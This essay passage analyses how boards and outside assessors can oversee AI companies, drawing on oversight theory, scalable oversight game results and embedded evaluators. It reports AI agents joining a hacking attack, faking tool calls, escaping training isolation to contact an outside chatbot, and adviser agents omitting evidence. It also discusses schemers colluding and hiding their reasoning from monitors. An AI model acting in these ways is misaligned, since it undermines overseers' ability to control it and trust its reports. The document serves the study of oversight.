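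AI advisers have already done work that people could not. After finding its fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per record, one person would have needed more than 380 working years to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

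That is useful evidence, but four incidents is a small sample. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. An earlier search, which also relied on AI agents, covered about 141,000 records but missed a set of records in which the models had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained the fourth incident, while assembling records to share with METR.

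Advisers have also made more serious mistakes. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a hacking attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident involved OpenAI's systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated it with colleagues there and at METR. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts that the investigators used AI agents to analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and that these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident. The major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

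A human overseer would have trouble noticing any of these faults. Someone who hasn't read the transcripts can't see what was omitted, and a confident tone is what a non-expert is most likely to mistake for competence. The transcripts can also mislead. Agents successfully faked tool calls, the steps by which a model runs a program or opens a file, in at least 96 transcripts.

### When the adviser is weaker than the agent

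Overseers will often have to choose between a strong adviser whose aims they doubt and a weaker one they trust. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well the weaker one does against the stronger one. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive or outwit the other. They measured strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. In a game that favors neither side, a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten times in eleven.

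They then estimated how likely oversight is to succeed when done in stages. A trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in a debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about hidden traitors), 10.0% in finding malicious code and 9.4% in a simulated conflict. Larger gaps lowered all four estimates.

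In a simplified version, adding stages doesn't always help, because each smaller step is easier but adds another chance to fail. In an even game, a checker 400 points weaker wins 9% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, it wins each stage 24% of the time but wins both only 6% of the time. Stages help if checking is easier than deceiving. If the checker's task gives it an advantage worth 400 points, the checker succeeds 50% of the time with one stage, 58% with two and 52% with four.

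Real oversight may go better than it did in the games, because an overseer can examine the same system many times and need not accept the system's terms, and one missed fault is not always a disaster. The games also used models available in 2025. Oversight worked best in debate, probably because an opponent can point out the stronger side's mistakes. Finding one malicious line in a program is much harder, and is closer to what an AI company would need from its advisers.

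### Who evaluates the advisers?

An adviser is another agent, so the overseer has to ask about its aims and competence too. Several advisers help only if they make different mistakes. If three independent reviewers each catch 90% of serious faults, only one fault in a thousand will get past all three, whereas three copies of the same reviewer may all miss the same one in ten.

The adviser and the agent may also have related aims. Karnofsky, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, includes AI systems checking each other among the reasons for optimism. Cotra describes how a developer could make use of a Sycophant's desire for approval by rewarding it for reporting other models' misconduct. Pessimists reply that Schemers don't care about approval, and that once they are powerful enough together, they would gain more by cooperating with each other than by helping people. An adviser from a rival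 company might be less likely to share the agent's aims, but the company using it would have to show its secrets to a competitor's product.

The board could test an adviser by asking outside experts to plant faults in the company's work and counting how many the adviser finds. This measures how well the adviser finds faults like those, but it doesn't show whether an adviser that reports planted faults would also report the fault that matters most, which is the King Lear problem again.

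*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can tell rigorous evaluators from those who are too friendly to the company. In Cotra's view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to take control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra works for METR and so has a stake in how people judge evaluators. A board could demand the same openness from an AI adviser, and pay people outside the company to check a sample of its conclusions against the original records.

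How much the board has to trust the adviser also depends on what the adviser concludes. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, one of the models assessed. If Claude points out that figures on two pages contradict each other, anyone can check, whatever Claude's aims are. But to rely on Claude's judgment that the assessment is sound, readers have to trust Claude already, and the assessment was supposed to justify that trust. A non-expert board that doesn't fully trust its adviser can therefore still use it to find problems that people can confirm, but should give its reassurances much less weight.

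## Controls that act before the outcome

An overseer can look for trouble itself or wait for other people to report it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, a congressional committee examines a sample of an agency's work, whether or not anyone has complained. With fire alarms, the committee makes sure citizens and interest groups can find out what the agency is doing, then looks into their complaints.

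McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because much of the time spent on patrols goes to checking work that turns out to be fine, and patrols can still miss the worst violations. But MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that committees also patrol, spending considerable resources on monitoring agencies, often after an alarm has shown them where to look.

An alarm helps an overseer only if it comes early enough to limit the harm. Undertakers could complain to Congress about the FTC's planned rule for their trade before the agency had finished it. But people who stand to lose from an irreversible decision at an AI company may hear of it only afterward. The overseer therefore needs alarms from people who know the plan in advance, most of whom work for the company or have its permission to look inside.

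### When to believe an alarm

A non-expert who can't follow the work may not be able to judge a complaint about it either. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, rejected the common assumptions that experts will always mislead legislators and that oversight is always enough to stop them. They modelled when legislators can adapt to the experts' advantage and when delegating a decision amounts to giving it up.

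Their later book *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) explains when a listener should believe someone who knows more. The speaker must have relevant knowledge and a reason to tell the truth, such as wanting the same thing as the listener. When their interests differ, the listener can still rely on the claim if somebody may check it, if lying brings a penalty, or if speaking up takes more effort than a person with a trivial complaint would make.

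Alarms from people with strong views can be nearly worthless. Suppose 5% of a company's projects are dangerous, an investigation costs 10, and finding a dangerous project is worth 100. One critic objects to 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the safe ones. When this critic objects, there is a 32% chance that the project is dangerous, so the board should investigate. Another critic also objects to 90% of the dangerous projects, but to 60% of the safe ones. Now an objection raises the chance of danger only to 7%, and the board does better to ignore it. (The figures are invented.)

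Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe the same problem in American courts. A judge who disagrees with two colleagues can write a dissent, which alerts the Supreme Court that the majority may have departed from the Court's doctrine. But a judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention.

A lack of complaints can also mislead overseers. Cameron and Gordon discuss work by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits. People complain when an agency wrongly refuses them, but not when it wrongly pays them. Likewise, an AI company's customers will complain if a model refuses a harmless request, but not if it helps them with something it should have refused. A board that relies on customers' complaints will mostly hear that the company's safeguards are too strict.

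### Procedures that expose a plan

In 1987 McCubbins, Weingast and the economist Roger Noll argued that Congress can get early warning of agencies' plans by controlling how they make decisions. Wiseman and Wright (2018) set out the argument in *Chevron, State Farm, and the Impact of Judicial Doctrine on Bureaucratic Policymaking*. A 1946 law requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and let people comment before it adopts the final version. This slows the agency down, reveals its plans and gives those affected time to object, so the agency can't surprise Congress with a finished policy.

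The procedure also influences what the agency hears. The groups that fought over the original law will usually fight over the rule too, so the agency faces much the same pressures as Congress did, and the groups that won in Congress are likely to win again. If the balance between the groups later changes, the agency should adjust without new instructions. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast compared this to an autopilot.

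Wiseman and Wright think court rulings have weakened this kind of control. Under President Carter, the highway-safety agency required airbags or automatic seat belts in all new cars by September 1983. Under President Reagan it cancelled the rule, but the Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary and told the agency to give better reasons. Procedures that slow an agency also slow a new overseer who wants to change its course. Wiseman and Wright also rely on the Chevron ruling of 1984, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, so that part of their argument is out of date.

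There is also some evidence that an agency's design restricts its choices without making it obedient. In a conference draft, *How Administrative Procedures Shape Agency Policy and Its Variability*, Anderson and Potoski (2013) studied federal grants from 1983 into the early 2000s. Some agencies had features that should make them easy for politicians to influence, such as many political appointees, while others had more protection, such as a board in charge. If the first group were more obedient, they should have given more money to the districts of legislators who held powerful posts or faced close elections, but they did not do so consistently. The protected agencies' spending did vary more, however, even after allowing for political circumstances.

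For irreversible actions, restricting an agent's choices may be enough, because a board that wants to rule out a few disastrous steps doesn't need its staff to follow its wishes on everything else. The study supports this only indirectly, since grants are routine decisions and it compared agency structures rather than notice-and-comment rules.

Hall and Miler (2008) argue that procedures reduce the need for legislators to intervene but don't remove it, because somebody has to respond once an alarm sounds. For example, a warning only informs a safety committee unless the committee acts on it.

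### Rules before the act or penalties after it

Reviews take time and money on every project, including the safe ones. Letting experts go ahead and making them pay for any harm they cause would be cheaper. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

Shavell found two general advantages in liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards. The first is that a company usually knows more than a regulator about its own risks and precautions, and will weigh them itself if it expects to pay for accidents. The second is that courts have to act only when harm occurs. The first advantage means that when experts know more than their overseers, there is a reason to prefer penalties after the act.

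But liability works poorly if the company can't pay for all the harm or may never have to pay. In a simplified version of Shavell's argument, a company takes a precaution costing c if

s × Δp × min(H, A) > c.

Here Δp is how much the precaution reduces the chance of an accident, H is the harm the accident would do, A is the most the company can pay, and s is the chance that it will have to pay.

Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and removes a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm. It saves society an expected $100 million. A company that has $10 billion and is sure to be held liable will take the precaution. A company with only $400 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it an expected $4 million, and it won't take it. A rich company with a 4% chance of having to pay would also save an expected $4 million, so it won't either. Companies can escape paying when the harm is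 spread among many people, appears years later, or is hard to trace to its source.

The threat of lawsuits may work well for ordinary damage, because a large AI company could pay for a great deal of it. But no company could pay for a permanent loss of human control over AI, and there might be no court left to order payment. A heavier fine wouldn't help, because the company can't lose more than it owns.

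A rule made in advance doesn't depend on s or A, but the overseer has to know what to require. If it can't tell which projects are dangerous, it has to impose the same precaution on all of them. Suppose one project in ten carries the 1% risk. Making all ten take the precaution costs $50 million and prevents an expected loss of $100 million, so the rule is worthwhile. If the harm were only $1 billion, the rule would prevent an expected loss of $10 million and would not be worth its cost. Even without the rule, a company that could pay the $1 billion and expected to be sued would take the precaution on the one risky project.

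Shavell concluded that society should generally use both methods. The example suggests that an AI company should require reviews for the most serious decisions and rely more on penalties for the rest.

### Reviews at OpenAI

A compulsory review has to come early enough to cover models that are never released. OpenAI never planned to release the research model mainly responsible for its July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so a review held just before release would not have examined it.

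OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model can't enter a new stage until a safety review has assessed both the model and its safeguards. The move from research to staff use is important because a model that staff use in their daily work can reach the internet, their messages and the company's source code. During research, OpenAI isolates models because it thinks it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

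Monitoring between reviews is a kind of police patrol, and it takes time to work. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. That was soon enough when the agent had only sent a few questions, but a model might need much less time to copy itself elsewhere.

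OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that same month, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training of frontier models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, each document would be a *safety case*, a full, evidence-backed argument about the risks of going ahead. Other dangerous industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

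A safety case puts the burden of proof on the staff, so a board can refuse a project until they have shown that the danger is small, instead of having to find the danger itself. An uninformed overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model could do the same if it could verify the evidence.

The board still has to judge the argument, but it can check some of the logic without knowing the field. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, is examining four claims that work much like a safety case. The claims are that (1) training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, (2) strong tests do not provoke subversion, (3) models have not attempted it during internal use, and (4) their reasoning would reveal it. A director can see that the second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts is much weaker evidence if a model can hide its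 reasoning. The director therefore knows to ask about the fourth claim, but may need an expert to say whether it is true.

Staff can also write a safety case to pass the review. In the nuclear planning that Miller reviewed, nearly every absurd assignment followed from some rule. A safety case can likewise follow its template and still omit a danger that nobody thought to list, which is a good reason to let outsiders see the evidence behind it.

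### Assessors inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulation, in which examiners have permanent desks at the largest banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The assessors are supposed to see that material and tell the public what they conclude.

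Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic also encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues.

Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on 12 September, but the agreements OpenAI announced in November are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Each has a defined task. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own monitoring may have missed.

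The terms come from Сизов, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's announcement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
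| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Claims based on talks with staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

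All three can tell readers whether redactions affected their conclusions. METR exercised this right in its November assessment of Anthropic by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from such a table that evidence is missing, but not whether it would have changed their minds.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Its pilot lasts six weeks, OpenAI approves the participants, and Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the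 subjects they will examine.

The companies' reasons for limiting publication are partly sound. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reports that the companies feared assessors would take trade secrets to rivals. The companies and the evaluators discussed having employees watch the assessors at work and barring assessors from working at two companies at once. But a detail about how a company trains its models may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger. Employees may also tell an assessor less if they know a colleague is watching.

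OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay makes sense for a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers, but it makes less sense if assessors find that a model already in use is dangerous and the company has no fix.

These limits should matter less to a board than to the public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's complete findings, including those about unreleased models, and Transluce can take complaints to it. But if the committee ignores a warning about an unreleased model, outsiders may never find out.

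The comparison with bank examiners is also incomplete. The law puts examiners in a bank, so the bank can't send them home. The AI companies invited their assessors and could decline to renew the invitation, which gives an assessor who wants to stay some reason to be lenient. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest but leaves this incentive in place. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

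### When employees raise the alarm

Assessors who visit for a few weeks depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who fear for their jobs may keep quiet.

Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher who has been talking to an outside assessor. The company says the researcher broke its rules on handling sensitive information, but the researcher says the real reason was a warning about a dangerous model.

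Either account could be true. A company that lets outsiders in needs rules about what staff may tell them, and someone can break such a rule while raising a legitimate concern. But the company could also use the rules as a pretext for punishing a critic, and an outsider would see a dismissal for mishandling information in either case.

The effect on other employees depends on what they believe. Suppose an engineer notices a danger and values reporting it at 10 and keeping the job at 100. If the engineer thinks a report carries a 5% risk of dismissal, the expected loss is 5, so reporting is worthwhile. If the researcher's dismissal raises that estimate to 15%, the expected loss is 15 and the engineer stays silent. This can happen even if the company's account is accurate, unless staff know exactly what the researcher did wrong and how to avoid it.

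OpenAI staff have at least one official way to raise a safety concern. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident. If people disagree about whether to publish it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes this group as made up of company leaders, so management can still block disclosure. Dissenting judges have a stronger position, because their colleagues can't stop a dissent from reaching the Supreme Court. A comparable rule for a company would let any safety researcher send a written objection straight to the board's committee, and require the committee's consent before management could dismiss anyone who had recently done so.

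With that protection, an employee who was about to be dismissed for ordinary reasons could file an objection to delay the dismissal, and the committee would have to investigate. Staff might also start objecting to too many safe projects, like the judge who dissents too often. A board can probably tolerate both problems more easily than a missed warning about an action it can't reverse.

### Requiring several approvals

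Overseers can also forbid an irreversible action until several parties have agreed to it. In the earlier example, three overseers wanted policies 2, 5 and 9, and an agent at 8 was safe if all three had to agree to remove it. Suppose the current policy is 5, the agent wants to move it to 8, and the move needs all three overseers' approval. The overseers at 2 and 5 will refuse. The overseers' disagreement therefore protects the agent's job but also prevents the agent from changing the policy.

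Approval by several people can also catch mistakes. Suppose one proposal in ten is harmful and each of three approvers judges it independently. Each wrongly approves 20% of harmful proposals and rightly approves 90% of safe ones. A safe action brings a gain of 10. The table shows the average result per proposal when a harmful action costs 1,000 and when it costs only 20. (The figures are invented.)

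| Who must approve | Harmful proposals that pass | Safe proposals that pass | Average gain if harm costs 1,000 | Average gain if harm costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 90% | −11.9 | 7.7 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% | −1.7 | 8.5 |
| All three | 0.8% | 72.9% | 5.8 | 6.5 |

Requiring a unanimous vote is best when mistakes are very damaging, and a majority vote is better when they are minor. A company that required unanimous approval for everything would lose more than a quarter of its good projects for little benefit.

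The advantage disappears if the approvers don't understand what they are approving. If all three rely on the same staff summary, and it misleads them about 20% of harmful proposals, they will all approve those proposals. Requiring three signatures then stops no more harmful proposals than requiring one. Each approver needs an adviser who has seen the original evidence, and preferably no two approvers should share an adviser.

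The rule also works only if staff can't bypass it. Suppose staff who want to take a harmful action have a 5% chance of being able to do it without permission. Unanimous approval lets through only 0.8% of harmful proposals, but the total risk is about 5.8%, and adding approvers can't bring it below 5%. In American missile crews, two officers must turn their launch keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. An AI company could similarly encrypt a model's files and divide the digital key among several people, so that nobody could open the files alone. But once they decrypt the files to run the model, someone with access to the machines may be able to copy it.

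Each additional party also makes deadlock more likely. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing a good proposal, three parties will all approve it 73% of the time, and seven only 48%. A party with a veto can also hold up a sensible decision until the others give it something unrelated. These are reasons to keep the list of approvers short and to state in advance which actions need their consent.

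Delay may also be dangerous if others are working on the same thing. Suppose each month of review brings a 1% chance that a less careful rival takes the step first, and that this would end in catastrophe half the time. Each month then adds about half a percentage point of risk. If the review reduces the project's own risk from 5% to 2%, it is worthwhile if it takes less than about six months. A board that can't estimate any of these numbers will find it hard to tell when the delay adds more risk than the review removes.

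The rule must also specify what happens when approvers don't answer. If silence counts as consent, staff can send a long document to a busy committee and wait for the deadline. OpenAI's committee is in a similar position, since a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. If silence counts as refusal, approvers can block an action without explaining why, but this rule is usually safer when the action is irreversible and waiting does little harm.

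Stopping an action should need fewer people than starting it. For example, if three governments run a project together, all three might have to agree before releasing a model, while any one of them could halt it. To prevent one government from using this power as leverage, a halt could expire after 30 days unless a second government supported it. The others would have time to examine the objection, but if neither supported a valid one, the release would go ahead.
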